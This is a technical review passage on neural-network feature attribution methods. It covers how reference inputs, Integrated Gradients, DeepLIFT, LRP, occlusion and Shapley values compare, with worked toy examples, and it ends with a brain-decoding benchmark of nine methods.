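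In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) use resting electrocardiograms (ECGs) as the reference to explain a network that recognises seven physical activities in 54 people. They chose resting ECGs because no living heart produces a flat line, and because cardiologists judge an ECG against one recorded at rest. Two recordings usually start at different points in the heartbeat, so a direct comparison can set a peak in one against a flat stretch in the other and produce spurious scores. To prevent this, Getnet and colleagues shift the resting recording by up to one heartbeat until it matches the other as closely as possible.

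The tall spike in each heartbeat scored low for almost every activity, while the smaller waves before and after it scored high. Getnet and colleagues find this plausible because exercise changes the spike least. But the reference, a resting ECG, also contributes to the result. Once the recordings are aligned, subtracting the reference largely cancels the spikes, so they would score low even if the network were sensitive to them. The resting ECG is also not neutral for the network, because sitting is one of the seven activities it recognises.

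### Zero in a map that is already a difference

In brain decoding, researchers often subtract one condition from another before giving the data to the network. A contrast map might hold each voxel's activity during a task minus its activity at rest. A zero in this map means that the voxel was as active during the task as at rest, so a reference of zeros has the same role as the resting ECG. A feature's Integrated Gradients score does not change when the feature and its reference value shift by the same amount, as long as the model responds to the underlying activity in the same way. Researchers who subtract the resting activity have therefore already chosen the reference, perhaps without realising it.

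Suppose a voxel's activity is 100 at rest, 100 when the person looks at faces and 108 when the person looks at places. Each additional unit lowers the faces logit by 1. If researchers subtract the resting activity, the voxel has a value of 0 for faces and scores 0, even though its lack of extra activity distinguishes faces from places. If they instead subtract the average of the two tasks, 104, the voxel has a value of −4 and scores 4. The score of 0 correctly measures what activity above the resting level contributed, but the score of 4 is more useful for learning what sets faces apart from places.

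A map of zeros is also unlike any real contrast map, since measurement noise alone makes some voxels differ from zero. And if the network was trained only on people performing tasks, it never had to classify a person at rest, so its output for a map of zeros is no evidence of how it represents a resting brain. The scores then explain a difference from an output that may mean very little.

### Testing references against each other

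Experiments can show how much the choice of reference changes the result. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the decisions of the image network ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet photographs. They recorded the network's confidence as pixels were added to an image in order of relevance, and again as pixels were deleted in the same order. Their measure, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

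| Method | Black image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The other two methods replace the straight line of Integrated Gradients with a different route. The guided version first changes the pixels with the smallest derivatives, and Kim and colleagues' spectral version restores coarse structure before fine detail. Each method does best with a different reference. The spectral route beats the straight line by 0.189 with a black image but by only 0.010 with a blurred copy. Someone who compared the methods using only black images would therefore credit the route with an improvement that a better reference could mostly have provided too.

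The figures do not prove that a blurred copy is more neutral than a black image, because a test that deletes pixels has to replace them with something and so has a reference of its own. In tests on 1,000 photographs, Sturmfels and colleagues found that references from the training data or uniform noise beat most others. A blurred reference did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels it removed. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the heatmap, all the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. Objects tend to be in the middle of photographs, so the centre of even a random heatmap is likely to fall on the object.

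In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) report much less dependence on the reference. Their network detects depression from electroencephalography (EEG), which here measured electrical activity through 19 electrodes on the scalp. The data came from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. They compared a reference of zeros with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the training data. They ranked the electrodes by relevance under each reference and describe the correlation between the two rankings as consistently high across the five rounds of cross-validation.

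These correlations are weak evidence that the reference hardly matters in EEG. Šarčević and Frid describe zero as the complete absence of a signal, but they had standardised every channel, so zero was the average of the training data, and their noise reference fluctuated around that average. They also averaged the absolute scores over time and people before ranking the electrodes, which can hide large differences between individual heatmaps. They call the second reference noise in their methods but "subject-specific local baselines" in their results, so it is unclear which comparison produced the correlations.

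### Hidden references

Gradient × input has an implicit reference of zero, although the user doesn't choose one. Cui and Fan (2026) show in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that it equals Integrated Gradients with a zero reference and a single step, using the slope at the actual input. Black pixels therefore also get no attribution in its heatmaps. Sarpong and Commey make the same connection but mistakenly call gradient × input the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around zero, which uses the slope at zero instead. For f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, the Taylor term is 0 and gradient × input is 3, while the output rises by 2 between zero and the input.

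An implicit reference can be harder to interpret than an explicit one. Cui and Fan criticise ODAM, which explains object detectors by multiplying gradients by the activations of an intermediate layer. Its implicit reference is a layer of zeros, and they see no way to identify a unique image that would produce such a layer, so it is unclear what the photograph is being compared with. Grad-CAM also multiplies derivatives by activations and has the same problem. Deep Taylor decomposition interprets LRP as using a root point for every unit, and there may not be a single input that produces all of these values together.

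The plain gradient escapes the choice, but only because it measures sensitivity. Any method that measures contributions needs something to compare the input with.

### Attempts to remove the choice

Cui and Fan propose choosing the reference based on the input alone. They show that an object detector given a black image still returns boxes and class scores, so an empty input seldom produces an empty output. In their view, the advice to choose a reference with a near-zero output seemed workable only because researchers mostly applied Integrated Gradients to classifiers, where softmax pushes most probabilities close to zero. They recommend accepting whatever output the reference produces and explaining the difference from it.

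That is sound advice, but it does not identify a neutral input. Cui and Fan allow any reference and prefer zeros because they believe people and models perceive images relative to black. The blood-sugar example shows why this preference does not carry over to other data. Cui and Fan also want to judge explanations by the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the output. With enough steps, Integrated Gradients can make this gap tiny for practically any reference, so the gap measures numerical accuracy and does not help in choosing a reference.

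*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines neutrality by the output instead. Its reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method starts from the actual input and alters it in small steps until the prediction is nearly uniform, then computes the scores from the gradients along this path. The user does not have to choose a reference input, but the method still has to find one, and many inputs can produce a uniform prediction. In the network that distinguishes faces from places, all four references below produce a tie. The scores are for the faces logit of the scan (2, 1).

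| Reference | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| (1.6, 0.2) | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| (1, 0.5) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.67, 0.67) | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Without the terms that keep its images smooth, FRInGe would end near (1.6, 0.2). With two classes, its steps follow the gradient of the difference between the logits, which is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂ at this scan, so it changes x₂ twice as much as x₁. Since the faces logit is also twice as steep in x₂, the score of x₂ is four times that of x₁. This ratio depends only on the slopes, not on how active the two points were. The method avoids an arbitrary reference input, but its scores partly measure sensitivity.

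Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six image networks. It was best on five of them in an insertion test that also checks whether the size of the scores matches the changes in confidence. A version of Integrated Gradients that follows a path of decreasing blur did better on ordinary insertion and deletion tests, although these used blurring, which may have favoured it. FRInGe did worse without its smoothing terms, so its results depend on assumptions about images as well as on the uniform prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the final prediction may not be quite uniform and that other kinds of data would need other smoothing terms. A uniform prediction also depends on the list of classes. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a uniform prediction gives dogs a far higher total probability than goldfish.

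Averaging over many references keeps a feature from being ignored just because it matches one reference value. As Sturmfels and colleagues concede, it still requires choosing a distribution of references. Averaging can also hide disagreement between references. In the product example, the references (1, 0) and (0, 1) give opposite explanations, (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose average is the same (½, ½) that the single reference (0, 0) gives. Reporting how much the scores vary between references would reveal the disagreement.

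A model can also learn during training what a missing feature looks like. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask as the reference for a language model trained to fill in masked words, so the mask already stands for missing information. Researchers could likewise train a brain decoder on scans with masked voxels, but they would have to decide to do so before training.

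## When the methods agree and when they differ

Two methods can explain the same decision differently even if they use the same reference input. Ancona and colleagues proved four propositions about when this happens for five attribution methods: gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, occlusion of one feature at a time, and epsilon-LRP, which applies the epsilon rule in every layer. The proofs treat ε as negligible, so their results for epsilon-LRP also hold for LRP-0.

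### One formula for three methods

A gradient is a sum over the paths from a feature to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights and slopes. Ancona and colleagues keep this calculation but replace the slopes. Let φ be a unit's nonlinear function, z the weighted sum that enters it (bias included), and z′ the same sum for the reference input:

| Method | Factor at each unit | Multiply the result by |
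|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | φ′(z) | xᵢ |
| Epsilon-LRP | φ(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | [φ(z) − φ(z′)] / (z − z′) | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |

Proposition 1 is the row for epsilon-LRP. To see why it holds, suppose that a unit's relevance equals its activation φ(z) times some number m. For the output unit, m is 1. An input to this unit with activation a and weight w receives the fraction a·w/z of the relevance:

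(a·w / z) · φ(z) · m = a · [w · (φ(z)/z) · m]

The input's relevance is again its activation times a number, which now includes one more weight and one more factor φ(z)/z. Repeating this step down to the features gives the formula. Proposition 2, the DeepLIFT row, needs little proof because DeepLIFT's multipliers already follow a chain rule. These two results let a programmer compute either method with ordinary gradient software by overriding the slope of the nonlinear functions.

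Integrated Gradients and occlusion also multiply the change in a feature by an average derivative, but they don't fit in the table because neither works in a single backward pass. Integrated Gradients takes the average while all the features move together from the reference to their actual values. Occlusion takes it while one feature moves and the others stay at their actual values.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed gradient × input in 2016 to sharpen heatmaps. Ancona and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, and they think the better reason for multiplying by the input is that it turns a sensitivity into a contribution.

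The LRP factor φ(z)/z behaves well for some nonlinear functions, such as tanh, and badly for others, such as the sigmoid. Because tanh is 0 at z = 0, the factor is its average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2 this average is 0.48, while the slope at that point is only 0.07. The sigmoid is 0.5 at z = 0, so dividing by a small z gives a large factor, 5.25 at z = 0.1 and about 50 at z = 0.01. DeepLIFT avoids this by subtracting the reference activation first. For z = 0.1 and z′ = 0 its factor is 0.25, close to the true slope. In experiments with sigmoid units, Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP concentrated its scores on a few features and produced no meaningful heatmap.

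### Networks in which four methods coincide

For a ReLU, φ(z)/z and the slope are both 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. This gives the first part of Proposition 3, that epsilon-LRP equals gradient × input in a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. For example, in the network that tells faces from places, LRP-0 gave 3 to x₁ and 9 to x₂ for the second scan, (1, 3). The gradient of the faces logit there is 3 for both features, and multiplying it by 1 and 3 gives the same scores.

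That network has a bias, which received −2 of the relevance. The match between LRP and gradient × input fails only if LRP passes the bias's share on to the features, although Sarpong and Commey write that it fails when a network has biases.

The second part of Proposition 3 requires a network without biases. If every φ(0) is also 0, a reference of zeros makes every z′ zero. The DeepLIFT factor then becomes φ(z)/z, so DeepLIFT equals epsilon-LRP.

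Integrated Gradients joins them if the nonlinear functions are ReLUs. Without biases, halving all the features halves every sum in the network, so no unit switches on or off between zero and the input. The gradient is therefore constant along the line, and its average is the gradient at the input. (The argument excludes inputs at which some sum is exactly zero, where a ReLU has no slope.)

The bias-free network from the section on backward decomposition, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) and y = h₁ − h₂, gives these scores for the input (1, 2):

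| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input, LRP-0, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Occlusion with zeros | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The plain gradient still differs from the four contribution methods, and it can also rank the features differently. At (4, 2), the same units are active and the gradient is unchanged, but the contributions are −4 and 3. The first feature now has the larger contribution in absolute terms but the smaller derivative.

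Occlusion and the Shapley value differ because they also evaluate the network at (0, 2) and (1, 0), which are not on the line from zero to the input. At (0, 2), for example, h₂ is off.

All four contribution methods amount to the same calculation on such a network. Their agreement is therefore a check on the software, but it adds no evidence that the explanation is right.

### Biases: saturation and thresholds

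Biases can split the four methods into two pairs. The saturated network of Shrikumar and colleagues computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) the hidden unit receives a sum of −1 and is off, so the gradient and gradient × input are both (0, 0). LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 1 at the output, which is the sum of a bias of 1 and a contribution of 0 from the hidden unit. The bias therefore receives all the relevance, and the features again score (0, 0). Leaving the bias out of the denominator wouldn't help, because LRP-0 would then divide by zero.

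DeepLIFT compares the hidden unit with its state at (0, 0), where both its sum and its activation were 1. The change in activation divided by the change in sum gives a factor of (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = ½, even though the slope at the input is 0. Both weights on the path from a feature to the output are −1, so each feature scores 1 × (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. Integrated Gradients also gives (½, ½).

For the single unit y = ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, DeepLIFT gave a score of 0.1 and gradient × input gave 10.1. LRP can give either, depending on how it treats the bias:

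bias keeps its own share: 10.1 for x and −10 for the bias

bias left out of the division, or its share passed on to x: 0.1 for x

A paper that reports only that it used LRP would leave a factor of about a hundred open here.

Integrated Gradients also gives 0.1 if the software uses enough points. The derivative is 1 only on the last hundredth of the line from 0 to 10.1. With 50 evenly spaced points, only the last one lies there, and the score is 10.1/50 = 0.202. With 1,000 points, the score is 0.101. With a single point, it is 10.1, the same as for gradient × input. An apparent disagreement with DeepLIFT can therefore be a numerical error, which the user can detect by checking the total.

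With two layers of ReLUs, even exact calculations can separate DeepLIFT from Integrated Gradients. Take

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂) − 1)

at (3, 1), where the output is 2. The sum in the unit for x₁ rises from −1 to 2, and so does the sum in the last unit, so DeepLIFT uses a factor of 2/3 for both. It gives x₁ a score of 3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1.33 and x₂ a score of 0.67. On the straight line, however, the last unit's sum rises slowly at first and faster once x₁ passes 1. The last unit is on for only half of the line, so Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and 0.5. DeepLIFT multiplies averages, whereas Integrated Gradients averages products.

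Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results in most networks, especially simple ones, and recommended DeepLIFT as a fast approximation. Sarpong and Commey present a theorem that the methods are equal for small changes to the input, and credit it to Ancona and colleagues. But the evidence in that earlier paper is experimental, and the example shows that the methods agree only approximately for changes of ordinary size.

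### Products

Some networks multiply activations by one another. In an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, units called gates multiply a signal to let it through or block it. Ancona and colleagues give a small example:

y = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

At (2, 1) both factors are 1, so the output is 1. The original DeepLIFT paper has no rule for products, and Ancona and colleagues use the ordinary derivative, under which each factor's multiplier is the actual value of the other. The first ReLU has a DeepLIFT factor of ½ and the second a factor of 1:

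x₁: 2 × ½ × 1 = 1

x₂: 1 × 1 × 1 = 1

The scores add up to 2, twice the actual change, because each feature receives credit for the whole product. Integrated Gradients follows the line (2α, α), on which the first ReLU is off until α = ½:

x₁: 2 × ∫ α dα from ½ to 1 = 0.75

x₂: 1 × ∫ (2α − 1) dα from ½ to 1 = 0.25

These scores add up to 1. Gradient × input gives 2 and 1, for a total of 3.

DeepLIFT's scores of 1 and 1 are the occlusion scores, since setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, but they don't correctly divide the output between the features. The problem also appears in trained networks. On an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative, DeepLIFT's scores differed clearly from those of Integrated Gradients. Ancona and colleagues advise against using this version of DeepLIFT for networks with products. LRP also needs an adapted rule for these networks.

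### When agreement hides a feature

The minimum of two features, min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is a bias-free ReLU network for features that are never negative. All four contribution methods must therefore agree on it with a reference of zero. At (3, 1) they give 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The ReLU's sum is positive on the whole line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the Rescale rule uses a factor of 1 and treats the unit as if it were linear. The network then reduces to

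x₁ − (x₁ − x₂) = x₂

and x₁ disappears. The smaller feature gets all the credit because it was the smaller one at every point on the line. But the output would be 0 without x₁, a fact that none of the four methods uses because none of them evaluates the network at (0, 1). Occlusion does, and gives each feature 1. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule and the Shapley value give ½ each.

Methods can also agree that nothing matters. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, describe a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack from chest pain (x₁) and from whether the pain gets worse with breathing and movement (x₂), which makes a heart attack less likely:

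y = ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂)

For a patient with both features, the output is 0. The gradient, gradient × input, LRP-0, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients all score both features 0, even though the output would be 0.9 without x₂. Completeness doesn't determine the right scores, because the output is also 0 at the reference and any two scores that sum to 0 satisfy it. RevealCancel gives x₁ a score of 0.45 and x₂ a score of −0.45. Dejl and colleagues consider this an underestimate, because x₂ cancels an effect of 0.9.

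They define a conflict as one set of features at least partly reversing the change that another set causes. By their count, gradient-based methods neglect conflicts in an average of 49 per cent of the neurons in fully connected networks. This figure doesn't measure the error in the final heatmaps, but it suggests that the heart-attack example is not an isolated case. Their own method, CAFE, tracks positive and negative influences separately and gave the most accurate scores on synthetic models with conflicting features.

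The table collects the five cases, with a reference of zero throughout:

| Method | Saturation (1, 1) | Threshold 10.1 | Product (2, 1) | Minimum (3, 1) | Conflict (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient × input | (0, 0) | 10.1 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| LRP-0, bias keeps its share | (0, 0) | 10.1 | needs a special rule | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
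| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (½, ½) | 0.1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (½, ½) | 0.1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | 0.1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, −0.9) |
| Shapley value | (½, ½) | 0.1 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (0.45, −0.45) |
| Actual change in output | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value have the right total in every column, and they still disagree in three of the five.

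### Why one score per feature is not enough

Occlusion gets the effect of removing one feature right, and a complete method gets the effect of removing all of them right. Ancona and colleagues define a property that also covers everything in between. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

sum of the scores in S = f(x) − f(x with the features in S at zero)

Sensitivity-1 is the definition of occlusion. If N is the total number of features, Sensitivity-N is completeness with a reference of zero.

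No method can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if features interact. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-1 requires each score to be 1. Removing both also lowers it by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to add up to 1, which contradicts Sensitivity-1. N features have only N scores but 2^N − 1 non-empty subsets, with one condition for each, so ten scores would have to meet 1,023 conditions.

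All five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear, at least on the data in question, and in that case they all give the same scores (Proposition 4). The "if" direction is simple because, in a linear model, every method gives each feature its weight times its value.

The proof of the other direction wrongly assumes that every nonlinear model contains two features that interact. The model x₁² + x₂² is nonlinear and has no interactions. At (1, 2), occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give 1 and 4, which satisfies every condition. Gradient × input gives 2 and 8, which add up to 10, while the model's output is 5. Curvature is therefore enough to make gradient × input miss the total, but only an interaction can make it impossible for any method to satisfy all the conditions.

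Deng and colleagues separate the two effects with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the output by a sum of terms in the features. Some terms involve one feature and others involve several. For f = x₁² + x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), where the output is 2, the expansion from the input back to zero gives

| Terms | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First-order terms | 3 | 1 |
| Own second-order terms | −1 | 0 |
| Half of the interaction term each | −½ | −½ |

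Gradient × input counts only the first row and gives (3, 1), as does epsilon-LRP in a ReLU network. Occlusion adds the second row and gives (2, 1). Integrated Gradients adds the third and gives (1.5, 0.5), the only one of these results with the correct total of 2. DeepLIFT treats each layer the way Integrated Gradients treats the whole network. ReLU networks have kinks, so they have no exact Taylor expansion. Deng and colleagues therefore consider a smooth approximation to the ReLU, so their analysis is a useful guide to ReLU networks but doesn't prove results about them.

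The interaction term belongs to both features together, and splitting it in half is a convention. After the split, a reader can't tell from a score of 0.5 whether the feature acted alone. Sarpong and Commey describe methods that score pairs of features, such as Integrated Hessians, which extends Integrated Gradients to second derivatives. Scoring pairs is rarely practical for voxels, since a scan with 200,000 voxels has about 20 billion pairs, and interactions can involve more than two voxels.

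Ancona and colleagues also measured how close the methods come to satisfying Sensitivity-n in trained networks. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and correlated each set's summed scores with the change in the output when they set those features to zero. The sets ranged from one feature to about 80 per cent of all features, and they averaged the results over a thousand inputs per dataset. Occlusion did best for small sets but got steadily worse as the sets grew. For larger sets, they prefer Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP.

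For a handwritten zero in a network with sigmoid units, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty area inside the digit, but occlusion did not. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them. Following occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. The researchers suggest that single pixels in the empty area matter little but many of them together matter a lot.

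In a shallow network that judged film reviews, all the methods gave the same scores, and the correlation was near its maximum for almost every n. Each word apparently contributed independently of the others. The deep image network Inception V3 was at the other extreme, and the gradient-based methods often got the sign of an effect wrong there. These correlations don't detect errors in the overall scale of the scores, since doubling every score leaves them unchanged. They also apply only to removing inputs by setting them to zero.

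### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) were the first to study how practitioners deal with such differences, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, the data scientists meant different top features, a different order of features or different signs. Almost all thought that the raw values of different methods were not comparable.

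Two methods can give the same feature opposite signs without either being wrong, because a feature can have a positive contribution and a negative derivative. One participant recalled that a past bankruptcy had contributed positively to a loan denial in one explanation and negatively in another. The participant was willing to trust the prediction only with the positive score.

Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures. Feature agreement is the proportion of the top k features that two explanations share, and rank agreement is the proportion that also have the same position in both. If one explanation ranks age, income and debt highest, in that order, and the other ranks age, debt and savings, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3. Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement for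 every kind of model and data. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction is below 0.5.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of answers, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. The study was small, but the result is unsurprising if the methods measure different things and users cannot tell which one is relevant.

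### What has to match before a disagreement counts

Sarpong and Commey argue that most reported disagreements reveal little about the model, because a difference between two explanations is informative only to the extent that the methods share four choices: what the absence of a feature means, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, and the distribution of the altered inputs. A plain gradient and a Shapley value share none of these, so agreement between them would be surprising. They recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing the references and the treatment of missing features, and then measuring each method's numerical error. A difference should count as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

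The choice of which output to explain can by itself reverse a comparison between contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid unit that receives x₁ + x₂, with a reference of (0, 0), where the output is 0.5. At (50, 0), x₁ contributes 50 to the logit and 0.5 to the probability. At (100, 100), it contributes 100 to the logit but only 0.25 to the probability, because the probability cannot rise above 1 and x₂ accounts for half of the increase.

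The choice of how to fill in missing features matters most when features depend on each other. Suppose a model returns x₁, x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, and both average zero. At (1, 1), replacing missing features with their averages gives Shapley values of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Inferring missing features from the known ones gives ½ to each, because x₁ can be inferred from x₂. Researchers disagree about which is better. Using averages means evaluating the model on combinations that never occur, such as (1, 0), while inferring missing features gives credit to a feature the model ignores.

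*GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement only between two explanations that are both local or both global and that score the same kind of thing, such as single features. Any disagreement between them must then come from how the methods fill in missing features or how they treat interactions. In the example with x₂ = x₁, it comes from filling in missing features, since the model has no interactions. In the example with the minimum, it comes from the treatment of interactions.

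Settings within one method can matter as much as the choice between methods. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, used occlusion to explain a network that detects floods in satellite radar images. They varied the size and shape of the covered patch and tried five kinds of replacement, including the darkest value in the image, the average of the unflooded class and a random shuffling of the patch's own pixels. Some of the heatmaps contradicted each other. Calm water usually looks dark in radar images, so a patch filled with the darkest value may look flooded when the researcher meant to remove information. Schlegel and Hänsch also warn that explanations can agree closely and all be wrong, as happens with the minimum and the heart-attack unit.

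The rule of Sarpong and Commey protects well against false alarms, but it is too strict about the path and the altered inputs. If two exact methods shared every choice, they would usually be the same method, and any difference would only reveal a software fault. A difference can be informative because one choice differs in a known way. In a model without interactions, occlusion and Integrated Gradients always give the same scores if they explain the same output with the same reference, so if their exact scores differ, the model must combine features. For x₁² + x₁·x₂ they gave (2, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), and the gap of ½ for each feature is half of the interaction term. Matching scores don't rule out interactions, since both methods give zeros for x₁·x₂ − x₁²·x₂² at (1, 1) although the features interact.

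## One brain-decoding decision, nine explanations

Differences between heatmaps are easiest to interpret when every method explains the same decisions of the same networks. In their 2023 brain-decoding benchmark, Thomas and colleagues applied nine methods from all three families to the same decisions of networks that identify mental states from fMRI data, then tested the resulting heatmaps in several ways.

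### Three experiments, thirty networks

The data come from three experiments. In the first, 44 people tapped the fingers of one hand, squeezed the toes of one foot or moved their tongue. In the second, 44 people looked at pictures of body parts, faces, places or tools and indicated whether each matched an earlier picture. In the third, 58 people felt heat on the forearm or looked at a photograph of a former partner while thinking about the break-up.

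For each trial, the networks received one brain map that estimated how strongly each voxel responded compared with rest. Thomas and colleagues set aside a fifth of the people for testing, only about nine in each of the first two experiments.

The networks have three or four convolutional layers, each producing only four or eight feature maps, and an output layer with one unit per mental state. For each experiment, Thomas and colleagues compared 192 configurations and trained the best one ten times, with different random starting weights and different splits of the training data.

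| Experiment | States | Mean test accuracy | Range over ten networks | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and rejection | 2 | 89.3% | 86.9–91.5% | 50% |
| Movements | 5 | 96.2% | 94.4–98.8% | 20% |
| Pictures | 4 | 77.8% | 71.9–82.0% | 25% |

Most of the methods have settings that affect the result. Gradient Analysis and SmoothGrad used absolute derivatives. Integrated Gradients used two references, a map of zeros and the average of all maps, and averaged the two results. DeepLIFT used the Rescale rule and one reference, which the article describes only as neutral. DeepLIFT SHAP averaged over 50 references drawn at random from the data. For LRP, Thomas and colleagues used LRP-0 in the output layer and the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 in the convolutional layers. Gradient × input, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM followed their standard definitions.

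All nine methods explained the network's output for the person's actual state, even when the network predicted a different one. In the picture experiment, more than one in five explanations therefore concerned a state the network did not predict.

### The maps for "faces"

Thomas and colleagues made one map per state by comparing each voxel's relevance in that state with its relevance in the other states, first within each person and then across people. A high value in the "faces" map means a voxel was consistently more relevant for faces than for body parts, places and tools. A voxel that was equally relevant for all four would not get a high value, however much the networks relied on it.

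They compare these maps with two others. One comes from a general linear model, the standard analysis in fMRI research, which tests each voxel separately for a difference in activity between faces and the other pictures. The other is a prediction by NeuroQuery, a program that uses 13,459 publications to estimate where researchers would expect activity for a phrase such as "face perception".

Most of the nine methods highlighted the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces and also stands out in both comparison maps. DeepLIFT SHAP marked only a small part of it. The linear analysis also found more activity for faces in parts of the superior temporal gyrus, the supramarginal gyrus and the precuneus, far from the fusiform area. Gradient Analysis, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation highlighted these regions too, and Guided Grad-CAM partly did.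 LRP, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did not, while DeepLIFT SHAP gave some relevance to the precuneus.

In the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, Gradient Analysis, SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT SHAP gave high positive relevance to some voxels that were clearly less active for faces. These attributions may still be correct, because low activity can also help a network recognise a face trial.

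### Four verdicts on each method

Thomas and colleagues measured the similarity between maps by their mutual information, which is how much we can learn about a voxel's value in one map from its value in the other. Unlike correlation, mutual information also captures nonlinear relationships. Suppose four voxels have values of −2, −1, 1 and 2 in the linear analysis and relevance scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2. The correlation is zero, but the first map determines the second exactly, and the mutual information is one bit. Mutual information suits this comparison because both raised and lowered activity can be relevant.

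The sensitivity methods matched the linear analysis and the literature best. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM came first in the group maps, followed by Gradient Analysis and SmoothGrad. An ordinary correlation with the linear analysis gave the same pattern.

Thomas and colleagues measured faithfulness with a removal test. They set the voxels with the highest relevance to zero, in increasing proportions up to half of the brain, and recorded the proportion at which accuracy first fell to chance. Accuracy fell to chance sooner with the rankings from DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and gradient × input than with those from the other four methods.

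Thomas and colleagues ran two randomization checks to test whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. In one, they gave a network random weights. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained networks for 1,000 passes through it, until the networks had memorised many of the false labels. These networks' accuracy reached 94.9, 76.0 and 84.0 per cent on the training data but stayed near chance on other data. An explanation that reflects the original network should look different for these altered networks, so low mutual information between the old and new maps is a good result.

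| Method | Resembles other evidence | Faithful | Sensitive to labels | Sensitive to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Analysis | yes | no | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad | yes | no | no | no |
| Guided Backpropagation | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient × input | no | yes | no | no |
| LRP | no | yes | no | no |
| DeepLIFT | no | yes | no | no |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | no | yes | yes | yes |
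| Integrated Gradients | no | yes | no | no |

The statistical analysis compared every other method with DeepLIFT, so a "no" in the last two columns means that a method did not clearly improve on DeepLIFT. Its maps may still have depended on the labels or the weights.

The first two columns do not follow the boundaries of the three families. Gradient × input, an extension of Gradient Analysis, has the same four verdicts as LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. These four methods and DeepLIFT SHAP measure contributions, while the other four mainly measure sensitivity. The agreement among the five is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them perform nearly the same calculation in a ReLU network. The benchmark therefore supports the distinction between sensitivity and contribution, but gives little reason to prefer reference-based attribution to backward decomposition.

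### Redundant voxels and the two-part advice

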